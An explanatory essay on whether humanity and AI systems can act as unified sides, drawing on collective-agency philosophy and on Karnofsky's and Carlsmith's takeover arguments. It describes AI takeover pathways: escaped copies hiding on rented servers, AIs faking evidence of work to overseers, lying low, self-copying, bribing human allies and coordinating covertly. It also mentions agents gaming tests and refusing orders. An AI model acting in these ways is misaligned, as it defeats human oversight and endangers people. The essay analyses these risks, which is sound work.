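# Human disunity and whether humanity can count as one side against AI

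## What it means to set humanity against AI

Warnings about advanced artificial intelligence often describe a conflict between humanity and AI. In the usual account, AI systems become capable enough to do research, run companies and operate weapons, their aims turn out to differ from their developers' aims, and humans lose control of the world. This account treats some eight billion people as one party, though they live in rival states, work for rival firms and disagree about many things, including AI. It often treats the AI systems as one party too. How much of the warning still holds if neither humans nor AI systems act as one party?

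It is easy to find writing that sets humanity against AI. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain every human being, even against "the combined forces of the entire world". The best-known public warning, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". Researchers and executives signed it in May 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run competing firms, as well as scientists at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and one from the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence.

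In September 2026 Altman and Amodei used the same language at the United Nations Security Council. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman as saying that "we could lose control of the future to AI". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that earlier that month the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". None of the three identifies a group smaller than humanity that would lose control.

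### The terms

A *model* is the trained program at the centre of an AI product. Engineers train it on huge amounts of text or other data until it can predict, classify or generate. The result is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, that a computer can run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes models as the engine of AI systems, which also include whatever surrounds the model, such as a user interface or a content filter. A chatbot, for example, is a system made up of the model that composes its replies, a website and filters.

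A *copy* is one running instance of a model. When ten thousand people question the same chatbot at once, roughly ten thousand copies answer them, all with the same parameters. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that code can be copied perfectly and at no cost, so the supply of hardware limits how many copies can run. Working from a report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The estimate is rough, and no such system existed when he made it, but it explains why people talk about AI "populations".

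An *agent* is an AI that makes plans and carries them out over many steps with little or no human oversight. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug in a company's software would open the files, try a fix, run the tests and perhaps hand part of the job to another agent.

A *misaligned* system has aims that conflict with those of the people it should serve. Suppose a firm that wants working software rewards a coding agent for passing tests, and the agent learns to rewrite the tests. This definition is incomplete until someone settles who "the people" are. The Singapore glossary refers to "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and an intention always belongs to someone. An agent that faithfully helps one country's army plan an attack on another is well aligned with the generals who gave it the job, but it is still a danger to the people under attack.

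An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain control of the world against the will of most humans. For example, the systems that run the world's power grids, banks and drones might permanently lock out their operators within the same hour. "Loss of control" is a wider term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and it adds that experts disagree about how likely and how severe such cases are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a gradual path to takeover, in which people hand decisions to AI a little at a time because it cuts costs and wins market share. It is harder to say whether this kind of takeover would be against anyone's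 will.

Finally, a *decisive strategic advantage* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority over all rivals to take complete control. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) tightens his definition by requiring the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make. The standard example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atom bomb. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* mentions serious discussion at the time of how to exploit that monopoly, including by setting up an unchallengeable world government, though it is far from clear that the early stock of bombs would have been enough. The superiority needed also changes over time, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not conquer it now.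 Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it. The definition applies to countries, as in the standard example, as well as to machines.

### Two complaints

Critics of the picture of humanity against AI tend to make one of two complaints. The *false-unity complaint* is that the picture assumes a unity humans lack. The *double-standard complaint* is that takeover stories implicitly pit a divided humanity against a united population of AIs. These complaints look contradictory, because the first implies that the stories assume too much human unity and the second implies that they assume too little.

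The Security Council meeting offers plenty of material for the false-unity complaint. Amodei asked the states there to put aside their differences and told them that "no leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone," according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). At the same meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any new global governance structure for AI. The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

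The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is "Risk to Humanity as a Whole"* reports that Altman told the council AI could go very badly in two ways. Humanity could lose control to AI, or a person, company or country could use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. In the second case, the enemy is human. A government that fears the second danger more has a reason to build faster, which is roughly the opposite of what someone who fears losing control to AI would want.

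Experts also disagree about whether there is an enemy. In October 2026 around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun did not sign. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with two of the most prominent signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but has argued that the recent security incidents mostly reflect engineering failures and not an existential risk.

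The double-standard complaint is that stories of AI takeover treat humans as divided but assume that AIs will act together. In a typical version, the humans race each other, ignore warnings and take bribes, while the AIs wait patiently and then all act at once. But AIs might not be so united, since several firms train different models and each firm adjusts its model in its own way for different customers. Even two identical copies might each have selfish goals. Karnofsky openly states the premise that AI systems "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". The complaint has more force against versions that leave this premise unstated.

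There are still reasons to expect some unity among AIs. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes takeover as tending strongly towards centralised decisions, because clones of one master program could fill all the available hardware. *Scenarios and branch points* includes both a "singleton" scenario, in which one agent improves itself until it holds a decisive strategic advantage, and a "multipolar" scenario, in which several agents stall before any of them gets that far, for instance because states have signed treaties against it. So in that paper the number of powerful AIs depends partly on how well humans have cooperated beforehand.

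The apparent contradiction disappears if one asks separately whom a takeover would harm, who would resist it, and who would attack.

People don't have to be united to be harmed together. A pandemic can threaten everyone, including people who hate each other. The Center for AI Safety's statement makes this kind of claim when it puts AI next to pandemics and nuclear war, so a list of wars and trade disputes doesn't refute it. The claim is safest when the harm is extinction. AIs that took over but left people alive might treat some of them rather well, and Karnofsky imagines AIs recruiting human allies by promising this. Some people would welcome being replaced, or say they would.

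Resistance is different because it requires people to act together, so the complaint about false unity has force here. In his words to the council, in The Korea Times, Bengio spoke of a threat "that none of its members would choose", which is about harm, and "that none can contain alone", which is about resistance. States that would never choose the threat may still fail to work together to contain it.

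People with very different politics can agree about harm. An open letter of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform all humans on essentially every cognitive task. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* lists among its signatories the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Prince Harry, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. But signing a statement takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of what any of these people would give up, or whom they would obey, if they had to resist something.

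*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) formally models the gap between harm and resistance as a contest between a "pro-human movement" and an "AI replacement movement", each of which can split into parts. The paper proves that whenever the replacement movement is sufficiently strong, the pro-human movement's chance of winning is highest when it is completely united and falls steadily to zero as the number of parts grows. The theorem describes a stylised contest and covers only large threats, but it treats human unity as a matter of degree, whereas the phrase "all of us" assumes complete unity. The paper also relates the movement's disunity to how strong its members *perceive* the other movement to be, so in this model a dispute like the one between LeCun and Hinton is part of the contest.

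The double-standard complaint applies to the attack. Anyone whose story needs many AIs to act together has to explain why they would, although there may be no joint attack to explain if control slips away through disruption or gradual handover. The two complaints seem to push the estimate of danger in opposite directions, so accepting both doesn't settle whether to be more or less worried. Taking human disunity seriously makes resistance look weaker and a takeover easier, while taking AI disunity seriously makes the attack look weaker and a takeover harder.

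### Two states and three firms

To keep the steps apart, suppose that two rival states, A and B, both have nuclear weapons. Firms X and Y are in A, and firm Z is in B. Each firm has trained one model, which runs in several million copies. A's army uses copies of X's model for planning and cyber defence. Banks and hospitals, some of them in B, use most of the copies of Y's model. Z has made its model open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters, so many copies run on computers in A, where Z cannot switch them off.

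One night some copies of X's model start moving themselves to servers that nobody at firm X controls.

A's leaders could order every copy of X's model shut down, but their army would then lose its planners while B was watching. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains why this is so unattractive. If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, a state cannot tolerate a rival getting it first. The same paper notes that such an advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation, which would be difficult. If A's leaders had been counting on X's model to give them that advantage, the copies might end up holding it instead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that this kind of plan may be fundamentally flawed, because advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own.

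B's leaders hear that something is wrong in A. They can help, wait or strike, but they cannot easily tell an escape from a cyberattack that A intends to deny. Firm Y stands to gain X's customers, unless the government panics and shuts down Y as well. Some people will want copies of Y's model to hunt for the missing copies of X's, and others will question whether that is wise. Millions of copies of X's model are still deployed, with exactly the same parameters as the ones that escaped. An engineer at X noticed something odd last week and kept quiet. A landlord is renting server space to a new client who pays promptly, has never appeared in person, and may be one of the missing copies.

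Parts of this are more realistic than they sound. Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that AI had attacked his company, which used AI to defend itself. The attackers were AI agents from OpenAI, an American firm. Mint reports that Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model for its defense because it faced fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

If we count only the two governments, the three firms and the three models, and assume, unrealistically, that each of the eight is united, there are 127 ways to sort them into two camps. "Humanity against AI" is one of them. Most of the others are implausible, and the count doesn't indicate which are likely. One split puts state A, firms X and Y and both their models against state B, firm Z and its model, and this is presumably the one that military planners have prepared for. In other splits, X's model opposes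 everybody else, or X's model and state B together oppose the rest.

The word "side" has weaker and stronger senses, and whether humanity counts as one side against AI may depend on which is meant. It is also unclear who is on whose side that night, or even whether the copies of X's model are all on the same side.

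## When a population counts as one side

People might call a group a side for several reasons. Left-handed people share a trait and perhaps nothing else. The residents of a valley that may flood could all be harmed by the same event. Workers on strike coordinate on a plan, and a limited company has a board that can decide for it. Humanity might be a side in one of these ways and not in the others.

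### Four senses and their tests

A *category* is a set whose members share a trait and can be identified without knowing what any of them wants or does. Humans clearly form one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), the philosopher Peter French calls such a group an aggregate, "merely a collection of people". Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, gives "Germans" and "men" as examples and notes that such groups may have no unifying attitudes or commitments.

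A population has a *common interest* when one outcome would leave all, or nearly all, of its members individually worse off than they would otherwise be. The members don't have to like or even know one another. Two enemies in a leaking boat have a common interest in keeping it afloat. *Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi, 2009) describes a dispute about who belongs to a "demos", a people that governs itself. One camp includes everyone a decision affects, which for a problem like climate change could mean the whole world. The other includes only people with a shared identity. On this second view, which the paper illustrates with the work of the philosopher Will Kymlicka, people share a "community of fate" only if they care about each other's fate. A common interest requires neither a shared identity nor concern for one another.

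A *coalition* exists when members coordinate on a plan. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of this for two people, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is demanding. Each must intend that they do the thing together, and intend to do it by way of both their intentions and through detailed plans that fit together, and both must know all this. Armies and trade unions rarely meet this standard, since many members never see the plan. A looser test is whether members would adjust what they do, for the sake of the plan, if other members did something different. Ten drivers who brake for the same deer are not a coalition, but ten who have agreed to block a road are, because if three stay at home, the other seven will spread out or call it off.

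A *collective agent* has procedures for forming aims and acting on them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose 2011 book on group agency is the standard reference, say such an agent needs states that represent how the world is, states that motivate it to change the world, and a capacity to process both and act on them. Many firms and governments plausibly qualify. The test is whether the group can turn its members' conflicting views into one decision that governs what it does.

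A poll of all eight billion people would not be enough to establish what humanity had decided, because a group's decision also depends on its procedure for combining its members' views. Suppose three governments agree to shut down an AI model if it is dangerous and a shutdown would work. The first government believes both. The second believes that the model is dangerous but that a shutdown would fail. The third believes that the model is harmless but that a shutdown would work. If they vote on each question separately, both pass by two to one and the shutdown goes ahead. If they vote directly on the shutdown, it loses by two to one. Petersson uses dilemmas of this kind, which Pettit and others have studied, to argue that even complete knowledge of what the members believe and want doesn't settle what the group will do unless one also knows the group's procedure.

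### Strangers who could have acted together

A population whose members don't act together might still count as a side if one could reasonably expect them to. In 1970, the philosopher Virginia Held asked a related question, whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible. In her examples, strangers watch an attack that perhaps none of them could stop alone, but that some of them could stop together. They have no way to make decisions together, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Held thinks they could have come up with one. She therefore blames the collection for "failing to transform itself into an organized group".

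Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, sharpens the difficulty by changing the case. A bully in a subway car is much stronger than any one passenger, but two passengers together could stop him. One passenger calls the police and asks the others for help, but they avoid eye contact. According to Held, if the collection is responsible for the failure, every member is too, though perhaps in very different proportions. Schmid objects that the passenger who tried did nothing wrong, even though she belongs to the collection that failed. A government that spent years seeking partners against a dangerous AI and found none would be in her position.

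The argument may not extend from a subway car to a planet. Stanley Bates replied to Held in 1971 that her strangers are less random than they look, since they face the same challenge and can talk to each other. Schmid adds that the passengers need joint attention, meaning they must be aware together of what is going on. Humans don't have joint attention to AI's danger while scientists like Hinton and LeCun disagree about it. Petersson would also narrow the blame. If an injured man dies under a girder that any two people could have lifted, every pair who failed to lift it is causally involved in his death, including pairs who had never heard of him. It makes sense to blame only those who could have helped and knowingly chose not to.

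The subway case is encouraging in one respect, because two passengers would have been enough. If a handful of governments and firms could contain a dangerous AI, the group that has to act together is small, and its members already know how to reach each other.

### Whether humanity could be an agent

In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins places humanity among the groups that all theorists agree are not agents. She follows the philosopher Carol Rovane's view that a group agent exists once there is a commitment to reaching a consistent set of beliefs and preferences for the whole group, and nobody has made that commitment on behalf of humanity.

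Collins nevertheless thinks that humanity has abilities. On her definition, a group that isn't an agent is able to produce an outcome if each member can do their part in a pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure it. Humanity is therefore able to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. The claim sounds silly because nobody has a reason to take part, but the ability would be obvious if aliens threatened to destroy the planet unless people touched their noses. Fifty philosophers chosen at random are not able to all hit the bull's-eye at darts, because they would need luck to succeed. By this definition, humanity is able to stop a hostile AI if some pattern of human behaviour would reliably stop it, even if people never act that way. Whether such a pattern exists depends largely on how strong the AI is.

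Most philosophers who attribute abilities to groups like humanity also attribute obligations to them, but Collins does not, because she thinks only something that can make decisions can have obligations. She considers three ways an unorganised crowd might seem to decide: everyone might happen to make the same decision, some might persuade the others, or each might commit on condition that the others do. In all three cases, she argues, only the individuals make decisions.

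She also imagines God or aliens ordering humanity through a giant loudspeaker to halt climate change. No listener could use the order to decide what to do. The order about noses was easier to follow because each listener knew their own part. "Resist the AI" looks much more like the climate order. A nurse who heard it would not know whether to unplug the hospital's scheduling system or keep it running for the patients.

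The philosopher Toby Ord is more comfortable with this way of speaking. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* (2020), he concedes that "humanity is not a coherent agent", but replies that members of every collective agent disagree and compete, and that people talk about a company's interests anyway. The comparison is a good defence of talking about humanity's interests, but a weaker defence of talking about its decisions, because a company has directors who can sign a contract for it. Ord also counts the dead and the unborn as part of humanity, but people not yet born can't join a coalition against a takeover, even though it could matter enormously for them.

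List and Koenig-Archibugi complain that writers on the global demos have asked too much about who belongs to it and too little about whether it could function. They think a population counts as a demos if its members could organise themselves democratically into a state-like agent, and they argue that this is possible in principle for the whole world. Koenig-Archibugi's *The Universal Republic* examines whether a democratic world state is feasible and desirable. Even if it is feasible, building one could take much longer than building a dangerous AI.

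### Five hard cases

| Population | Category | Common interest | Coalition | Collective agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity facing a virus | Yes | Nearly complete | Sometimes | No |
| Humanity facing hostile aliens | Yes | Depends on what the aliens want | Possible | No |
| A country in civil war | Yes | Weak | Two or more | Often two rivals |
| An occupied country with a resistance and a puppet government | Yes | Most people | The resistance; also the collaborators | The puppet government |
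| A million copies of one model, working for rival customers | Yes | Depends on the copies' aims | Only if they coordinate | Not without further organisation |

Ord mentions the eradication of smallpox as a project too big for any single country. Humans managed it as a coalition, without becoming a single agent. The virus was only a category, yet it had already devastated the Americas. So an opponent can be deadly even if its members have only a trait in common. A million copies of a model with the same dangerous fault could also do a lot of damage without a plan.

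Whether hostile aliens would unite humanity depends largely on what they want. They are the usual example of an enemy that would, and even the jurist Carl Schmitt, who denied that humanity could wage war, limited his claim to enemies on this planet. If the aliens want the Earth empty, nearly everyone has the same reason to resist. But if they want to rule it, they will need human governors, translators and informers, and some people may help them in return for privileges.

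In a civil war, people in both camps are still citizens of the same country. They may all prefer a quick peace to the country's ruin. But each camp may also prefer winning a ruined country to losing an intact one, and in that case their common interest in peace has very little influence on what anyone does. Each camp may have its own army, treasury and cabinet, and both may claim to act for the whole country.

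The occupied country shows that the four senses aren't stages that each build on the last. Its puppet government has ministries, police and voting rules, so it passes the test for a collective agent about as well as any other government, but it acts in the population's name largely for the occupier's benefit. The resistance may represent most people's interests yet have hardly any procedures. If AI systems took control of the world and left parliaments and courts running, humanity might look better organised than ever and still not be a side against them.

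The copies are the hardest case. One copy might negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller. If each copy wants only what its customer wants, the copies are as opposed as their customers are. If training gave them all a further aim, such as getting free of human control, they share an interest that their customers may not know about. If each copy cares only about keeping *itself* running, their similarity makes them competitors for the same hardware.

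Collins's point about identical decisions also applies to copies. Suppose a million copies refuse the same order in the same minute, and each would have refused whatever the others did. They are acting separately, like the drivers who braked for the deer. This may be little comfort to the operator, since every copy has refused. The difference between acting separately and acting together would matter for a plan that gave copies different jobs, because each copy would then have to rely on what the others were doing.

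### Extinction and takeovers with human winners

Extinction comes closer than any other outcome to being bad for everyone, because it kills the people who helped the AI along with those who fought it and leaves nobody to reward. Exceptions include successionists, who would welcome or at least accept replacement by AI, and perhaps people who expect to die soon and care little about what happens afterwards. Nearly everyone else has an interest in preventing it.

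This doesn't make them a coalition. If ten firms are building dangerous AI, each might gain 2 units by continuing while adding one percentage point to the chance of extinction, which each firm counts as a loss of 100 units. The added risk is an expected loss of 1 unit for the firm, so it does better by continuing, whatever the other nine do. When all ten continue, each gains 2 units and loses 10 on average. Every firm would prefer that all ten stop, but without an enforceable agreement they all continue. List and Koenig-Archibugi give the shortage of mechanisms to prevent free-riding as one reason the world tends to provide too few global public goods.

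People who want to avoid extinction can also disagree about how much risk to accept. Someone with an incurable disease might accept a 5 per cent chance of extinction for a good chance of a cure. A government might accept the same risk to avoid certain defeat by a rival. Neither wants extinction, but each has a reason to oppose a ban on building advanced AI.

Even the common interest is weaker if a takeover leaves people alive, because the outcome is no longer the same for everyone. If AI systems seized control, treated most people badly, and gave one person in a hundred wealth and protection, about 80 million people would gain. The other 99 per cent would still have a strong interest in stopping the takeover, but that interest would be shared by most people rather than nearly everyone, and the 80 million might include many of those who run power stations and command troops.

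A gentler takeover could weaken the common interest further. The test compares a takeover with the life each person would otherwise have, and a prisoner in a labour camp may be worse off than they would be under a fairly indifferent AI. People also act on what they expect, so a promise of good treatment could divide them before anyone found out whether it was true. A nearby human enemy can make such an offer more attractive, as war with the Aztecs made an alliance with Cortés attractive to the Tlaxcalans. If the AI would eventually kill its helpers too, they share everyone else's interest in preventing the takeover, but they would have to realise this in time.

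### What common claims need

Humans need only be a category for it to be true that "AI could kill every human". The claim that preventing this should be a global priority, which is roughly the Center for AI Safety's statement, gives people everywhere a reason of their own only if they share an interest in preventing it. They do share an interest in avoiding extinction. The same claim about AI takeover in general is harder to support, because some people might expect to benefit from a takeover.

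The claim that "humans would just switch it off" assumes a coalition, at least among the people who control the switches. The claim that humanity would fight back assumes a larger one. Karnofsky assumes a coalition of all humans when he claims that AI could defeat all of us combined, but only for the sake of argument. The prediction that "the AIs" will rise up together assumes a coalition among the AIs.

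"Humanity is losing control of its future" is ambiguous. It could mean that humans hold all the positions of power now and soon may not, which only treats humanity as a category. It could also mean that humanity has until now been making decisions about its future as a group, but that would require a collective agent that has never existed.

Taken literally, "Humanity should pause AI development" and "humanity must decide what it wants from AI" also need a collective agent. One can usually rewrite such sentences as advice to particular governments, firms and voters. This is close to what Collins recommends, since she thinks each agent has obligations that derive from the world's shared problems. "Humanity could strike a deal with the AIs" is harder to rewrite, because a deal that one government signs doesn't bind the others.

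## What takeover arguments assume about unity

Karnofsky wrote *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* in 2022 for readers who found the idea of AI going to war with humans comical. He sets aside whether AI systems would want such a war and asks only whether they could win. He treats humans as more united than they are and the AIs as highly united, and these two assumptions affect his argument very differently.

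### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 somebody builds an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer. Bostrom and others had based their arguments on superintelligence, which might invent weapons that nobody could resist. Karnofsky thinks AIs no cleverer than people would be dangerous enough, because there could be so many of them.

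Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies, based on Cotra's report, assumes that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He uses 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train the first human-level system and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be over 100 times the size of the United States armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion.

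These 2022 estimates depend heavily on their inputs. If running a copy cost ten times as much, there would be 30 million copies, and if it cost a tenth as much, there would be 3 billion. Karnofsky thought Cotra's central assumptions would give a larger number than his own.

He regards several hundred million copies as a starting point. The copies could earn money as programmers, scientists and traders, and use it to rent hardware for more copies. They could also research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He thinks this could quickly lead to a population of billions, with an economy at least as big as the human one.

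Karnofsky then introduces the premise about unity by asking readers to imagine that "for some weird reason, humans consistently design AI systems" that work together to overthrow humanity. He doesn't say what the reason might be.

The AIs in this story could still be stopped if everyone realised what they were up to, because humans could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. The AIs need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", somewhere to run servers and build things without interference. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might stay on their developer's own servers and fake evidence that they are hard at work. From there they could design weapons, build robots and break into computer systems until they were able to overpower everyone else. In the meantime most of them behave well, just as people planning a revolution avoid attacking a police station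 when they have no hope of winning.

Much of Karnofsky's takeover scenario needs little unity among AIs. Copies that never communicate can still multiply and make money, and one hostile group could set up a headquarters. The final attack needs more unity. Karnofsky thinks it could succeed especially if AIs across the world joined in, including most of those humans were trying to use for help.

### What "combined" concedes

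Karnofsky's "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" supposes a united human side that has every army and factory and no defectors. If AIs could defeat that side, they could presumably defeat a humanity whose governments weren't cooperating. The objection that humans are divided therefore does little to weaken this argument and, if anything, strengthens it.

Human rivalry could even give AIs a headquarters. In a scenario from one critical response to the essay, the United States and China are in a race in the years before 2036. Out of fear of the other, each state puts its AI research in a guarded site with its own power supply, designed to survive missiles and keep out hackers. If the AIs inside turned against their operators, they would already be somewhere very hard to shut down.

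Even if AIs could defeat a united humanity, they might not be able to defeat a divided one, for two reasons. Division sometimes makes a population harder to conquer, because there is no single government to capture. Human divisions may also carry over to the AIs. Two rival states could each train their models to distrust the other's, so the rivalry that weakens the human defence would also divide the attacking AIs. The inference from a united humanity to a divided one is only safe if the AIs are equally united in both cases.

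The argument is much weaker if the AIs aren't united. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so a balance of power will stop any one of them from bringing down civilisation. He calls it reasonable against many horror stories, but says it doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. In that case, he writes, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

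Comparing the totals for humans and AIs helps predict who would win a conflict only if each group acts as one side. The balance-of-power objection is that the AIs might not all be on one side, and Karnofsky answers it by supposing that they are. His answer follows from that premise but gives no independent reason to accept it.

### A ledger of who fights

To illustrate how much depends on this, suppose that AIs as a whole and humans as a whole each have 100 arbitrary units of strength.

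| What the AIs do | What the humans do | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attack | All resist | 100 | 100 |
| All attack | 30 per cent resist | 100 | 30 |
| 60 per cent attack, the rest defend humans | All resist | 60 | 140 |
| 60 per cent attack, the rest defend humans | 30 per cent resist | 60 | 70 |
| 60 per cent attack, the rest stay out | 30 per cent resist | 60 | 30 |

When everyone fights for their own kind, the forces are equal. If 40 per cent of the AIs defend humans instead, the defenders have more than twice the attackers' strength. If those AIs and most humans stay out of the fight, the attackers have a two-to-one advantage, although they are no stronger than in the previous case. The last two rows differ only in what the other AIs do. An AI that changes sides shifts the gap in strength twice as much as one that stays out, because it strengthens the defence as well as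 weakening the attack.

The totals would not stay equal if AIs multiplied as Karnofsky expects. Suppose the AIs have 1,000 units and humans still have 100. If 60 per cent of the AIs attack and the rest defend alongside every human, the attackers lead by 600 to 500. If only half of the AIs attack, they trail by 500 to 600. More generally, if the AIs' total strength is N, and every human and every other AI defends, the attackers need more than ½ + 50/N of the AIs to outweigh the defenders. That is about 67 per cent when N is 300 and 55 per cent when N is 1,000. When N is 100, the attackers can only equal the defenders, even if every AI attacks. As N grows, human unity matters less, and the result depends almost entirely on how the AIs split. Karnofsky expects N to be large, so his argument depends far more on his premise about AI unity than on his generous assumption about human unity.

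The ledger leaves out surprise and speed. The attackers choose the moment, and the defenders may not know that there is an attack. AIs that can finish within hours don't need to worry about humans who would take days to resist. The ledger also treats every unit as equally useful, but a few AIs that engineer a virus could do more damage than millions that process invoices, and having more defenders may not help against a virus. Control of weapons is even harder to count, because a drone fleet that belongs to an army but takes its instructions from an AI could be counted on either side.

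Takeover arguments probably also underestimate the human side. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that AI agents should be compared with humans who have the best available tools, including AI tools that have no goals of their own. If a firm can build an agent that finds security holes, it may also be able to build a scanner that finds them for a human engineer. Grace allows that some jobs might have no equivalent tool, and that agents would keep an advantage where events move fast.

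*The Polarity Problem* gives a more hopeful reason to care about AIs that defend humans. Suppose each superintelligent system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has roughly a 10 per cent chance of a safe outcome. If there are many, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and humanity may survive if that is enough. In the ledger, if humans and AIs have 100 units each, the humans and a tenth of the AIs would have 110 units against 90. If the AIs have 1,000 units instead, the humans and their AI allies would have 200 against 900.

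The hope also depends on the systems failing independently. If they all came from much the same training process, a 10 per cent chance of alignment might mean a 10 per cent chance that nearly all of them are aligned and a 90 per cent chance that hardly any are. Having many systems would then be little better than having one.

### The coordination premise under attack

Readers of Karnofsky's essay objected to the coordination premise soon after he published it. One reader split the premise into three parts: the AIs would have to want to act together, be willing to, and be able to. On the last point, Karnofsky suggests in a footnote that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. The reader asked what would stop a human from posing as an AI and asking about the plans, or stop the AIs' overseers from reading the emails.

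The same difficulty affects cleverer methods, such as inspecting each other's code, that might let AIs trust one another. A technique that reveals one AI's intentions to another would probably also help the firm that owns the first AI see them. It is therefore odd to imagine AIs that understand each other perfectly while their developers understand nothing. AIs might still be able to read each other in ways no human could, but anyone who claims this should explain how.

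A hostile AI that escapes and lies low until it is strong enough to win also takes a risk by waiting. Developers will keep building other AIs in the meantime, and one with different aims might attack first or seize control for itself. A hostile AI with rivals therefore has a reason to move early, while it is weaker and humans have a better chance of stopping it. Karnofsky's patient revolutionaries avoid this pressure only if they already trust each other.

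Others doubted the comparison with revolutions. Karnofsky uses it to argue that warning signs may not help, because people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. But organising very large numbers is hard, and one reader pointed out that slave revolts have historically failed. Another noted that civil wars involve many competing interests, whereas an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, so humans would have more incentive to unite against it. That is a fair point about incentives, but it does not show that humans would manage to unite.

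Karnofsky replied that the essay was only about what would happen if AIs did aim to defeat humanity. He thought it was unclear whether AIs would share many goals or coordinate more easily with each other than with humans, but he considered both at least reasonably likely if developers built all of them in very similar ways. That possibility is a reason to take the premise seriously, and evidence about how real AI systems behave together could strengthen or weaken the case for it.

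Karnofsky states his assumption of AI unity before his argument starts, so the charge that he hides it is wrong. It would be fairer to complain that he doesn't defend the assumption and then relies on it to dismiss the balance of power. The charge does apply to people who repeat his conclusion without the premise. "There will be more of them than us" is frightening, but it describes a war only if the AIs are fighting on the same side.

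### Arguments that need fewer AIs to agree

Other takeover arguments assume less unity among the AIs. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage by how many AIs have to take part and whether they have to work together.

| Kind of advantage | What the AIs have to do | Carlsmith's view of the chance of avoiding it |
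|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over | Good, if the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs try, and work together | Worse |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power within a short period, without necessarily working together | Worse still |
| Long-term correlation | The same, spread over a long period | Better than for the short period, because humans have time to respond |

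To gain a unilateral advantage, an AI would not need the agreement of other AIs, but it would need enough power to overcome them and every government. Grace doubts that being somewhat cleverer than a person would get an AI very far, since most human power comes from the knowledge and tools that societies accumulate. She observes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally clever mathematician.

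A lone AI could try to increase its numbers by copying itself. Karnofsky describes a scenario in which humans are cautious and run very few AIs. Anyone who obtained enough computing power could then create a large AI population, a situation Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI might break into some servers, make a few copies, recruit a few people and build up from there, without help from the AIs of rival firms.

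An AI that has made a million copies of itself may no longer count as one AI. In a later essay, Carlsmith suggests that the simplest rule may be to count each running copy as a separate AI. He thinks copies of the same model are more likely than other AIs to share long-term goals, but each could also want power for itself, like clones of a psychopathic egoist. A story about a single dominant system can therefore still assume unity without saying so. The double-standard complaint doesn't apply if the system works as one process with one plan, but if it wins by copying itself, the story needs a reason for the copies to stay loyal to each other or to the original.

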